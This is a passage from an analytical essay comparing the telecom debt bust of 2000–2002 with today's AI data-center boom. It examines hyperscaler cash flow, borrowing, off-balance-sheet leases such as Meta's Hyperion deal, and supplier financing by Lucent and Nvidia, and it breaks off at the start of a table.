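Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, 221 days after it raised the $1 billion. It listed $22.4 billion of assets, which was $10 billion more than it owed. But companies record a network in their accounts largely at what it cost to build, and Global Crossing needed cash to pay interest. It couldn't expect to sell its cables for close to what they had cost, since the most likely buyers were telecom companies with similar problems.

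The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that between 2000 and 2004, American companies sold more than $30 billion of telecom networks abroad to foreign buyers for $4 billion, about 13 cents on the dollar. These were the kind of fire sales that Shleifer and Vishny had described a decade earlier.

Global Crossing's shareholders lost their entire investment, but its founder, Gary Winnick, had sold $700 million of stock before the collapse. Much of the company's cable network is still in use.

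If the company had raised all its money from shareholders, it would have built the same cables and faced the same competitors, and prices would have fallen just as far. But with no interest to pay, it could have waited for traffic to grow, as long as its revenue covered its running costs. The investment would still have been bad, but the company went bankrupt because its debt payments came due before traffic had grown enough to cover them.

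But heavy debt didn't always lead to bankruptcy. Level 3, another new builder with heavy debts, avoided it, although its shares fell 95 percent. One of its founders recalled in IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) that the company was spending about $110 million a week at the height of the boom.

### Shares fell before most of the defaults

If debt had started the dot-com crash, large defaults should have come before the fall in share prices, or at least at the same time. Gensler's figures for telecom funds and capital spending can be set beside the main credit events:

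| Year | Average telecom fund | Telecom capital spending | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −35% | Peak | Defaults rising |
| 2001 | −40% | −15% | Junk default rate reaches 9.98% |
| 2002 | More than −50% by October | −30% (estimate) | Global Crossing and WorldCom file for bankruptcy |

An investor with $100 in the average telecom fund at the start of 2000 had $65 a year later, $39 at the end of 2001 and less than $20 by October 2002. About three-quarters of the loss came before the two famous telecom bankruptcies, Global Crossing's in January 2002 and WorldCom's that July. The Nasdaq had peaked in March 2000, 22 months before Global Crossing filed.

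Defaults therefore can't explain how the crash began, but they may have prolonged it. Many smaller companies defaulted in 2001, when telecom funds lost another 40 percent, and lenders who had just lost money on one network were unlikely to finance the next. In Powell's account, too, the debt trouble followed the crash. Investors hurt by the dot-com crash began demanding a return, telecom companies cut prices to win customers and pay down debt, and there wasn't enough revenue for all of them.

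Gensler expected telecom capital spending to fall by another 10 to 15 percent in 2003. After the two previous declines, that would bring it to about half its peak, which matches Noam's figure for the industry. Debt was only part of the cause. Companies didn't need to build more cable because there was already too much, but investors were also demanding that they use their cash to repay debt and buy back shares instead of investing it.

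### Why the recession was mild

The United States was in recession from March to November 2001, but the downturn was mild for most households. Simon Wilkie, the FCC's chief economist, told the hearing that output had still grown by 0.3 percent over the year, and later revisions raised that to about 1 percent. Unemployment rose from around 4 percent to nearly 6 percent. Industrial production fell by 7.2 percent between June 2000 and December 2001, which was about average for a recession.

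Part of the explanation is that telecom was too small to do more damage directly. Its capital spending peaked at 1.0 to 1.2 percent of output. Halving that over three years removes about 0.2 percent of output a year, before counting the effects on suppliers and laid-off workers. Business investment also fell outside telecom, and the country suffered the terrorist attacks of September 2001, so the bust cannot have caused all of the recession.

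Consumers also kept spending, which Wilkie called an anomaly because the fall in share prices had destroyed so much of their wealth. He pointed to a housing boom and to personal incomes, which had almost recovered to their earlier level by 2002. Interest rates had also fallen a long way. The Federal Reserve had raised its main rate to 6.5 percent by May 2000, but by the time of the hearing the government was paying only 1.7 percent to borrow for three months.

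The banks survived mainly because other investors had bought so much of the bad debt. Junk bond funds passed losses on to their shareholders, and unlike banks, they had no capital requirement that could force them to cut other lending.

Banks also lent to telecom companies, usually in groups that shared each loan. Losses on these loans hurt the banks, but telecom made up a small part of their lending, and they entered the recession with plenty of capital. Only 4 federally insured banks failed in 2001 and 11 in 2002, compared with 157 in 2010, after the housing bust.

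The telecom bust is therefore good evidence that debt can devastate an industry and its lenders. It also suggests that a trillion dollars of troubled corporate debt need not cause a financial crisis. A similar bust today could spread further if banks and insurers had larger hidden stakes in the private credit funds that lend to AI companies.

### How large each boom was

If the AI boom is about the same relative size as the telecom boom, a bust would be easier for the economy to absorb than if it is much larger. Two papers by BIS researchers seem to disagree about its size. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* said it was "not particularly large by historical standards". In July, *The AI investment race* ranked it among the largest technology-driven investment booms in American history. Both claims can be true because the papers compare it with different booms.

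The January bulletin included booms in property and mining. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to the economy. The July paper ranks only technology-driven booms in the United States, so its ranking excludes both, along with Britain's railway mania of the 1840s. The paper does discuss the railway mania as a historical parallel. That boom took over 7 percent of British output, according to IEEE ComSoc.

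The estimates also count different kinds of spending. One of the highest comes from the research firm TS Lombard, reported in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026).

| What the estimate covers | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data centers, their equipment and IT factories, mid-2025 | About 1% | *Financing the AI boom* |
| The same categories, as estimated in July 2026 | 0.8% | Aldasoro and colleagues |
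| US spending on AI and data center infrastructure, forecast for 2026 | About 2% | Roeloffs |
| Rise in US spending on all IT equipment and software, 1994–2000 | About 2% | *Financing the AI boom* |
| US spending on all IT equipment and software, mid-2025 | 5% | *Financing the AI boom* |
| US telecom capital spending at its peak in 2000 | 1.0–1.2% | Quartz |

The January bulletin concluded that the AI boom was half as large as the dot-com boom. But it compared a narrow measure of the current boom, data centers and IT factories, with the increase in a broad measure in the 1990s, all business spending on computers, communications equipment and software. On the broad measure, total IT spending had reached 5 percent of GDP by mid-2025, above its peak in 2000. The AI boom looks smaller when measured by the increase in spending because IT spending was already high when it began.

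The bulletin also predates most of the spending in 2026. TS Lombard's forecast implies at least $640 billion of American investment for the year, more than 80 percent of a worldwide total of $800 billion. Aldasoro and colleagues' July estimate is puzzlingly low by comparison. One possible reason is that it uses the January bulletin's method, which estimated equipment spending from construction spending by assuming that equipment costs three times as much as the building. That method misses some spending when chips become a larger share of the cost.

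The BIS annual report of June used a third measure, each boom's investment as a multiple of its level just before the boom. This is useful for comparing speed, but it can make a small industry look much larger than it is. Industries that grow from $10 billion to $40 billion and from $100 billion to $400 billion have both quadrupled, although the second would do far more damage if it collapsed.

Telecom is the most relevant comparison for Brewer's argument, because that is where the debt was. TS Lombard forecasts that AI investment in 2026 will be nearly twice as large, relative to the economy, as telecom's capital spending was at its peak. Aldasoro and colleagues' narrower estimate puts it somewhat below that peak. The higher figure seems closer to the truth for 2026, given what the hyperscalers alone are spending, although some of their data centers are abroad.

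A boom's size is not a reliable guide to its aftermath, however. *Financing the AI boom* compared economic growth during past booms with growth in the year after they ended. It found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average, and slowed most after the dot-com boom, which was small relative to GDP. The 2001 recession was still mild. Growth fell a long way because it had been unusually fast, but output for the year still rose. The comparison covers only a handful of booms.

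### Premise 4, corrected

Brewer's premise needs to distinguish the dot-com crash from the telecom bust. A more accurate version would be: *The dot-com crash began as a collapse in share prices, and it helped bring down telecom companies that had borrowed heavily to build networks. Debt turned many of their failed investments into bankruptcies and cost their lenders most of what they were owed, but it did not cause a banking crisis or a deep recession.*

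## Whether the hyperscalers can carry their debt

Global Crossing went bankrupt because it owed interest before it had enough customers to pay it. The main objection to Brewer's comparison is that the hyperscalers already have enough customers. Their advertising, software, shopping and cloud businesses bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the companies could pay their interest even if the new data centers earned nothing. Anders Persson of the investment firm Nuveen, who analyzed technology bonds in the dot-com years, recalled in Gerut's *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’* (2026) that most borrowers then had no free cash flow and some had no revenue.

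Balance sheets from late 2025 support him. The research firm CreditSights put the hyperscalers' liabilities at 48 percent of their assets, compared with just under 80 percent for S&P 500 companies, Quartz reported. The investment firm M&G expected some hyperscalers to have leverage of 0.4 to 0.7 times even after selling billions of dollars of bonds, compared with an average of just under three times for American investment-grade borrowers.

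Morgan Stanley puts the group's leverage in early 2026 at 1.8 times earnings, much higher than M&G's figure. Analysts get different results depending on whether they subtract cash from debt, count leases and include Oracle. TrendForce, which subtracts cash and leaves out Oracle, finds average leverage close to zero.

The bond manager PIMCO (2026) also concluded in May that the stronger hyperscalers looked far better than telecom companies had at a comparable stage. But it expected their capital spending to grow faster relative to their starting assets than telecom's had in the late 1990s, and it warned that their finances were getting worse.

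### Cash flow, company by company

Profit is a poor test of whether the hyperscalers can pay their debts. Alphabet reported a $112 billion profit for the second quarter of 2026, but 69 percent of it was a paper gain on its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Its free cash flow turned negative in the same quarter.

The table therefore uses cash. Amazon's figures come from its published results (2026), Alphabet's from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), Meta's from Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), Microsoft's from 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), and Oracle's from Moltzen. A few entries are sums or differences of other entries. Moody's grades of Aa2 and Aa3 correspond to AA and AA- on S&P's scale.

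| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | High investment grade |
| Alphabet, year to September | $179.5 billion | $159.8 billion | $19.7 billion | Aa2 (March) |
| Alphabet, quarter to September | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | |
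| Meta, quarter to September | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Aa3 (March) |
| Microsoft, quarter to September | More than it spent | $45.2 billion | Positive | High investment grade |
| Oracle, quarter to August | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion | BBB- (July) |

Amazon's row covers a full year because its quarterly figure is doubtful. Moltzen gives $42.4 billion of operating cash flow for the quarter, the same amount as the company's negative free cash flow for the whole year. The match may be a coincidence or an error.

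Amazon has a shortfall because it chose to build so much. Its spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in a year. If it had spent only as much as the year before, its free cash flow would have been about $52 billion. Its operating profit margin was the highest in its history.

Alphabet's case is less clear, since its operating cash flow fell by 13 percent from a year earlier. Much of the drop was money tied up in unsold goods, unpaid customer bills and similar items, which absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter. Without that, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But Alphabet's plan for 2026 requires another $63 billion to $73 billion of capital spending in the last quarter, so it probably needs outside money again even if those items return to normal.

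Meta's free cash flow was $10.6 billion a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes that the company's capital spending includes principal payments on finance leases, which work much like purchases on credit. Meta also has bills unrelated to AI. On the day it published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, about three-quarters of what its operations bring in each quarter. Meta plans to appeal.

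The debt is spread unevenly among the five companies. Early in 2026 they owed about $420 billion in total, by Gerut's count. Oracle, which has the smallest operating cash flow in the table, owed about $124 billion of that. Alphabet had $46.5 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2025 and $126.8 billion in cash.

Credit ratings show the same divide. Meta's rating would have to fall seven steps to reach junk and Alphabet's eight, while Oracle's is one step away. Moody's warned in February that investors should watch both the debt on the companies' books and the leases that had not yet begun. According to the investment firm Janus Henderson, Alphabet and Meta had to pay 10 to 15 basis points more on new bonds than on their existing debt. That premium is small for such highly rated borrowers, but they used to pay none.

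### How many times over they can pay the interest

Goldman Sachs projected that the five hyperscalers would generate $778 billion of operating cash flow in 2026, about 78 times the roughly $10 billion of interest they paid in 2025. Under American accounting rules, companies subtract interest before they report operating cash flow, so the $778 billion is what would remain after interest payments.

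The companies' interest costs are rising. Murugaboopathy reported that Goldman expected the five companies to sell about $250 billion of bonds in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027. At an assumed 5 percent, those bonds would add $32.5 billion a year, bringing their total interest to about $43 billion. If the companies repaid none of their old debt and their cash flow never grew, it would still be 18 times their interest, or nine times if it halved.

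The five companies could also pay off the debt itself fairly quickly if they stopped building data centers. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, used their filings to calculate total borrowings of $430 billion, or about seven months of operating cash flow. Even Bloomberg's higher total of nearly $700 billion equals about eleven months of that cash flow.

Most of the debt is also long-term. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) cites Meta bonds that run to 2065 and a 100-year note from Alphabet, which won't need refinancing during a bust.

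Global Crossing's interest was about $1.1 billion a year. By the same calculation, it would have needed $87 billion of operating cash flow to cover that interest 78 times, nearly four times the recorded value of all its assets.

Late in the dot-com boom, some telecom companies also spent more than 150 or even 200 percent of their operating cash flow on construction, according to TrendForce. A company with $1 billion of operating cash flow and $2 billion of capital spending has to raise $1 billion a year. After three years of borrowing that much at 9 percent, it owes an extra $270 million a year in interest, more than a quarter of its operating cash flow. If lenders then refuse to fund a fourth year, it still owes that interest but can't afford to finish its network.

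Global Crossing is an extreme case, though. Amazon and Alphabet are more like the Bell companies and Deutsche Telekom, which survived the bust, than like any of the new network builders.

### How fast the cushion shrank

TrendForce reports that the largest cloud companies spent 40 percent of their operating cash flow on capital projects in 2023. The estimate for 2026 was about 94 percent, close to the 96 percent that Goldman's figures imply.

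Bank of America put the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow at $378 billion in 2023, and Goldman's projection for 2026 is roughly double that. Capital spending grew about fivefold over the same period, from around $150 billion to $750 billion, so the money left over fell from about $227 billion to $28 billion.

Even that $28 billion was probably gone by October. Melissa Otto of S&P Global put the consensus forecast for technology infrastructure spending at $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Her figures may not cover exactly the same companies as Goldman's, but $790 billion is more than the operating cash flow Goldman expected from the five in 2026. To fund $1.2 trillion themselves in 2027, they would need that cash flow to grow 54 percent in a year. Goldman's projection for 2026 was 35 percent above Bank of America's estimate for 2025.

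Such forecasts also go out of date quickly. In mid-May, analysts still expected capital spending of $870 billion in 2027, which would have kept it at 94 percent of operating cash flow.

Chinn doubted his own analogy because these companies could fund themselves. That reason had weakened by the third quarter, when current cash flow no longer covered capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. S&P forecast in August that free cash flow would be negative at every hyperscaler, but Microsoft was still an exception. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide, with some of Microsoft's rivals relying more heavily on investors.

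### Why they borrow a third of the cost

By Goldman's estimates, the five hyperscalers could just about pay for everything they built in 2026 with cash from their operations, leaving $28 billion. Goldman still expected them to borrow $250 billion, equal to a third of the building cost, which would give them about $278 billion for other uses.

The companies pay some of their cash to shareholders. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that it paid out $10.2 billion in dividends and share buybacks in the quarter to September. At that rate, Microsoft alone would pay out $41 billion a year, more than the whole group's surplus. The companies also have to repay old bonds and make lease payments, and some buy stakes in AI developers.

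Combined figures can also understate how much money the companies need, because each has to pay its own bills. In the year to September, Amazon was short by $42.4 billion and Alphabet had $19.7 billion to spare. Together they were short by $22.7 billion, but Amazon still needed the full $42.4 billion from savings or investors.

Companies also raise money before they need it. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, when its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. The $32 billion it raised beyond that shortfall would cover about half of the capital spending it planned for the next quarter.

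Long bonds are arguably a sensible way to pay for buildings and power lines, which will be useful for decades. They are less suited to chips, because a company that finances chips with a 30-year bond will still be paying interest long after it has stopped using them. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter went on short-lived equipment such as processors. A year earlier, the share was half.

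Some of this borrowing is optional, because a company can cut its buybacks before it misses a payment to lenders. Alphabet already cut its buybacks to zero in the third quarter.

### Oracle, one step above junk

Oracle has much less room for more debt. In November 2025 Barclays warned that Oracle's credit rating could fall to BBB-, according to Quartz, and S&P lowered it to that level on 9 July 2026. Bank of America expected Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029. Repaying all of Oracle's late-2025 debt would have taken 7.4 years of operating income, while the usual limit for an investment-grade company is 2.5 to 3.5 years.

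Thoelcke reported that Oracle's interest expense rose 55 percent from a year earlier to $1.4 billion in the three months to August, and that its long-term debt was $117.7 billion. At that rate, Oracle would pay $5.6 billion a year in interest, more than half of what all five hyperscalers combined paid in 2025.

Oracle could still easily afford the interest, since its operating cash flow for the quarter was 16 times as large. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 7.4 years of operating income, even allowing for Oracle's fast growth. The reason may be that customers paid in advance, which raises cash flow before it raises income and might not happen again. Oracle's difficulty is the $28.5 billion it spent on construction and equipment in those three months. In February it had said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026 by selling bonds and shares.

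If Oracle's credit rating fell to junk, its existing interest payments would mostly stay the same, because the rates on ordinary bonds are fixed when they are sold. But many funds that can own only investment-grade debt would have to sell their Oracle bonds, and Oracle would have to find new lenders in the smaller junk market while still needing tens of billions of dollars a year. A downgrade by one agency might not cause this, since many funds rely on ratings from two or three.

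### CoreWeave and SpaceX

CoreWeave is much closer to a telecom company of 2000 than any hyperscaler is. It had $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, according to Thoelcke. Its liabilities were about 96 percent of its assets, twice the hyperscalers' share. If its assets were worth 5 percent less than recorded, it would have no equity left.

That wouldn't bankrupt CoreWeave by itself. Its liabilities include more than loans, and a company can operate with negative equity as long as it pays its bills. But CoreWeave would have little to offer a lender who wanted more collateral, and selling new shares gets harder when the share price drops, as CoreWeave's did in early December.

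SpaceX is harder to classify. The $86 billion from its June share offering could have repaid its $25 billion of new bonds three times over. But the yield on one of its 30-year bonds rose from about 6.7 percent at the sale to 7.3 percent by mid-July, according to TrendForce. A rise of that size lowers the bond's price by about 7 percent. Lenders seem worried about how fast SpaceX will spend the share money rather than whether it has enough now.

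### If AI revenue came in at half

None of the hyperscalers reports its AI revenue in a way that makes it easy to test what would happen if customers paid half as much for AI. The table therefore uses a harsher test, which removes half of all cloud revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, and assumes no cost savings. The figures are for the quarter to September, with Google Cloud's revenue taken from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Operating income is profit before interest and tax.

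| Company | Quarterly cloud revenue | Revenue lost | Operating income before | Operating income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | $23.0 billion | $28.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $15.5 billion | $40.6 billion | $25.1 billion |
| Microsoft (Azure only) | $33.2 billion | $16.6 billion | $45.9 billion | $29.3 billion |

All three would still be profitable. Even Amazon, which depends most on its cloud business, would earn about $20 billion a year, twice the interest that all five hyperscalers paid in 2025. Meta would lose little income directly, because 98 percent of its revenue comes from advertising. But it would have spent well over $100 billion a year on data centers that earned less than it had hoped, and its advertising revenue could grow more slowly because AI helps it sell advertisements.

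But they couldn't keep building at the same rate. Amazon's operating cash flow would drop by as much as $92 billion a year, to about $76 billion, against capital spending of $211 billion. It would have to cut that spending by almost two-thirds or borrow about $134 billion a year. Contracts it has signed would limit how quickly it could cut. Amazon's lenders would still be repaid, but its suppliers would lose orders and its shareholders could lose a great deal, as Cisco's did after 2000.

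Oracle might or might not be able to keep paying its debts. If its operating cash flow halved to about $11.6 billion a quarter, that would still be eight times its interest payments. But if it kept building at the same rate, it would be short by $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, well above the $45 billion to $50 billion it planned to raise in 2026. It would probably lose its investment-grade rating and have to stop most construction. Whether it then missed payments would depend on its leases and on whether OpenAI could honor its $300 billion contract in a year when AI revenue had halved.

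SpaceX would probably keep paying for as long as its cash lasted, and could make that cash last longer by building less.

A neocloud has much less time. Suppose one owns $100 million of chips and owes $80 million on them at 9 percent interest, repaid over five years. In the first year it owes $7.2 million in interest and $16 million in principal. If it rents out the chips for $45 million and spends $12 million on power, space and staff, it has $33 million left to cover $23.2 million in debt payments.

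If the borrower's revenue halves, it has $10.5 million left after running costs. That covers the interest but only $3.3 million of the principal due, so it is $12.7 million short. In Minsky's terms, it has gone from a hedge borrower to a speculative one within a year, and it needs a new loan secured on chips that now earn half as much.

Long contracts would protect the neocloud for a while, because its customers have promised to pay whether or not they use the chips. But the contracts help only as long as the customers can pay, and some neoclouds depend heavily on AI developers that are losing money. If those customers failed, the neocloud would probably miss debt payments within months. Its lenders could seize the chips, but they would be trying to sell them at a time when the hyperscalers also had too many.

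## Leases, outside vehicles and suppliers that fund their customers

Much of what the hyperscalers have promised to pay is not in their bonds. A lease on an unfinished data center doesn't yet count as the tenant's debt, but the developer can already borrow the cost of construction from a bank against it, and that loan is on the developer's books.

An ordinary lease stays off the tenant's books only until the building is ready, when the tenant has to add the value of the remaining rent to its liabilities. Keeping a data center off the books for longer takes a more elaborate deal. The best-known example is the deal for Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Louisiana. *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by the Columbia University economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, analyzes that deal.

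### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta first planned to build Hyperion itself. It then set up a joint venture in which it owns 20 percent and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent. As a minority owner, Meta doesn't include the venture's debt in its own accounts.

Beignet, a company created for the deal, sold about $27 billion of bonds, according to Schmedders (2026) in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. That debt is about 90 percent of the project's value, which leaves the owners with a stake of about $3 billion. PIMCO bought about $18 billion of the bonds.

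Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58 percent. Interest at that rate comes to about $1.8 billion a year. Thirty-year government bonds yielded less than 5 percent at the time, and Meta's own 30-year bonds yielded 0.98 percentage points more than the government's, so Meta could have borrowed the money more cheaply itself. It pays extra, through the rent, to keep the debt off its books and to be able to leave.

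Meta rents the campus under five consecutive four-year leases, which can run until 2049. The rent pays the bondholders. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the venture has $1.12 of cash for every $1 it owes on the debt, so a fall of about 11 percent in that cash would use up the margin.

### What happens if Meta leaves early

Meta can leave each time a four-year lease ends. If it does, the campus goes up for sale, and if it sells for less than an agreed floor, Meta has to pay the difference. This promise is called a residual value guarantee.

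For example, suppose the venture still owes $24 billion when Meta leaves, and the floor is $22 billion. These figures are invented, but they show who would bear the loss:

| Sale price | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | Nothing |
| $22 billion | Nothing | $22 billion | $2 billion |
| $12 billion | $10 billion | $22 billion | $2 billion |

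If the price of the campus falls below the floor, the lenders' loss depends only on whether Meta can pay. Accordingly, when S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative, it did the same for Beignet and for Sopaipilla, a vehicle that had borrowed about $12.5 billion for a similar Meta campus in El Paso, Texas.

Meta would be most likely to leave during a glut of computing capacity, when the campus would also sell for the least. The guarantee would therefore cost the most at a bad time for Meta. But Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in the quarter to September, and at that rate they would cover a $10 billion bill in about a month.

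The combination of short leases and a guarantee can keep the obligation off Meta's books even after the campus opens. Under accounting rules, a tenant counts future renewals only if it is reasonably certain to renew, and a guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. If there is a 60 percent chance that Meta renews and a 40 percent chance that it leaves, neither outcome may be likely enough to count, although one of them must happen. *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* describes this gap as one of Van Nieuwerburgh's main concerns. He doesn't conclude that AI is a bubble, and thinks it is too early to say that these deals endanger the financial system.

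### From $1.2 trillion to $4 trillion

Estimates of the off-balance-sheet obligations differ mainly because they include different commitments. Ma reported in July that Moody's put the hyperscalers' total at $1.2 trillion, including more than $820 billion for data centers still under construction. Moody's considered the obligations equivalent to debt because they commit the companies to large rent payments.

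Nikkei's count that month was $1.65 trillion, eight times as much as four years earlier. It also covers chips and servers that the five companies have agreed to buy but not yet received (Yamada, 2026, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*). If Nikkei and Moody's counted leases the same way, that equipment would account for most of the $450 billion difference.

By October, Bloomberg's count for the same five companies was nearly $3 trillion, as 龙玥 reported in *本轮AI狂潮* (2026). It included leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. The Next Web reported later that month that the total had passed $3 trillion and included energy contracts and some items unrelated to AI. Real growth also accounted for part of the increase since July. Nikkei had used accounts published before four of the five companies reported second-quarter results, and Yamada warned that the total might rise when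 they did.

Two central banks then published wider counts. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion at seven companies. The European Central Bank (ECB) found more than $4 trillion at eight.

| Count | Companies | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, in Ma | Hyperscalers | Debt-like obligations, mostly for data centers under construction | $1.2 trillion |
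| Nikkei, in Yamada | The five hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun, undelivered chips and servers | $1.65 trillion |
| Bloomberg, in 龙玥 | The five hyperscalers | Leases, purchase commitments and guarantees | Nearly $3 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | The five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Over $1 trillion of leases, over $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
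| ECB, in Lichtenberg | The same seven and Anthropic | All off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |

Anthropic may account for much of the gap between the last two counts, though the methods also differ. It rents computing power from several of the other companies, so some of its commitments are their future revenue.

### How much of it is like debt

The leases are the part most like debt, because the company owes fixed payments for years once the developer delivers the building. But the Federal Reserve adds up the future payments at face value, and warns that the total is "not directly comparable" with debt. A lease at $10 million a year for 15 years counts as $150 million. At 5 percent interest, $104 million today would cover all of those payments, so the lease is equivalent to about $104 million of debt.

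If every lease in the Federal Reserve's count were like this one, $1 trillion of rent would equal about $700 billion of debt. The same seven companies expected to have more than $800 billion of debt on their books by the end of 2026, so counting the leases would nearly double their debt.

Purchase commitments are also binding, but most resemble future capital spending more than past borrowing. If Amazon agrees to buy $10 billion of chips in 2027, forecasts of its capital spending for that year probably already include the purchase, so adding the commitment to them would count the same money twice. Amazon will need to borrow for the chips only if its cash runs short. In a bust, though, the commitment would limit how quickly Amazon could cut its spending.

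Guarantees are the least like debt. The Federal Reserve counts them at the most a company could have to pay, but Meta's guarantee at Hyperion may cost it nothing if it stays there until 2049.

The leases look manageable for the hyperscalers as a group. Spread over 15 years, $1 trillion is about $67 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $778 billion of operating cash flow that Goldman Sachs projected for the five in 2026. Oracle is again the exception. Nikkei put its off-balance-sheet obligations at $273.3 billion at the end of May, more than 30 times the level four years earlier. If all of that were rent spread over 15 years, Oracle would owe $18 billion a year, over three times its current interest bill. Meta's total was larger, at about $420 billion, but Meta brings in far more cash.

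### Who lent the money

The hyperscalers' promises support debts held by many kinds of lenders. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing". In a typical deal, private credit funds and other large investors buy the vehicle's debt, while banks give it funding lines, which are loans it can draw on when needed.

In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* found that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI companies, almost 8 percent of all their loans, up from almost nothing. It projected that these loans would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. BIS's later figure of about 15 percent covers information technology as well as AI, so the two figures don't show that AI's share doubled in six months.

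If all those AI loans defaulted and lenders recovered 20 cents on the dollar, as bond investors did in the telecom bust, private credit funds would lose about $160 billion, or 6 percent of their lending. Most of these funds lock up investors' money for years, so a loss of that size would not necessarily start a rush to withdraw.

The losses would be uneven, though. Only about a fifth of private credit funds had lent to AI companies, yet such loans made up about 5 percent of the average fund's lending. If that average includes the funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI companies have about a quarter of their lending there. They were also charging AI companies almost the same spread as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1. Either these lenders saw no unusual risk in AI, or they were charging too little for it.

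The BIS figure also leaves out much of the lending that passes through outside vehicles. It covers loans by private credit funds to companies that a data service classifies as AI, big data or cloud businesses. It probably excludes PIMCO's $18 billion of Beignet debt, because PIMCO held that debt in bond funds. According to 许, vehicles and similar structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks hold about half of it.

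These holdings can change quickly. By late October 2026 PIMCO had sold about half of its Hyperion debt at a profit. It had also sold about half of the $10 billion investment it made in an Oracle data center in April.

### What Lucent and Nortel lent

In the telecom boom, equipment makers lent new network builders the money to buy switches and cables. The makers recorded the sales immediately, even though the loans might never be repaid.

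Lucent was the largest telecom equipment manufacturer in North America. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz writes in *Circular Financing* (2025) that it had committed to lend customers $8.1 billion, or 24 percent of its annual revenue. Nortel, its main rival, had committed $3.1 billion, of which customers had borrowed $1.4 billion. Cisco had committed $2.4 billion.

Lucent's dealings with the phone company Winstar show how such a loan could fail. Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. When Winstar got into trouble, Lucent refused to lend it a final $90 million. Winstar filed for bankruptcy, and Lucent wrote off $700 million. Winstar was one of 47 local phone companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

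Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad customer debts in 2001 and 2002, equal to 43 percent of what it had committed to lend. Across the industry, suppliers failed to collect between 33 and 80 percent of their customer loans. At those rates, Nortel would have lost roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion on the loans its customers had drawn.

Losing customers hurt Lucent much more than the bad loans did. Its annual revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. Some of the lost sales had existed only because Lucent was lending customers the money. Others had depended on banks and bondholders who stopped lending at the same time.

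Lucent and Nortel both survived the crash. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel didn't file for bankruptcy until January 2009. Prof G Media wrongly wrote in a July 2026 comparison of these loans with AI deals that neither company survived.

### What Nvidia and the cloud companies do

Nvidia mostly buys stakes in its customers instead of lending to them. In September 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in ten instalments of $10 billion, each due when OpenAI had installed a certain amount of computing capacity. The first instalment valued OpenAI at $500 billion. OpenAI planned to lease Nvidia's chips, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia."

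Nvidia also held a $3 billion stake in CoreWeave, which had spent $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia later promised that until 2032 it would buy any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell.

Tunguz calculated in 2025 that Nvidia's investments and commitments, about $110 billion, equalled 67 percent of its annual revenue, nearly three times Lucent's proportion. Nvidia's revenue has since grown so much that, at the rate of the quarter it reported in November 2026, the same $110 billion would be about 24 percent of a year's revenue, the same proportion as Lucent's.

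Cloud companies have similar arrangements with AI developers. Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing to it. Microsoft's long partnership with OpenAI combined a stake, a contract to supply computing and a share of OpenAI's revenue, so Microsoft would lose on both the stake and the revenue share if OpenAI did badly.

### The same $10 billion, counted three times

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends the money on computing from a cloud company, which then spends it on the chipmaker's chips.

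| Step | Chipmaker's accounts | Cloud company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
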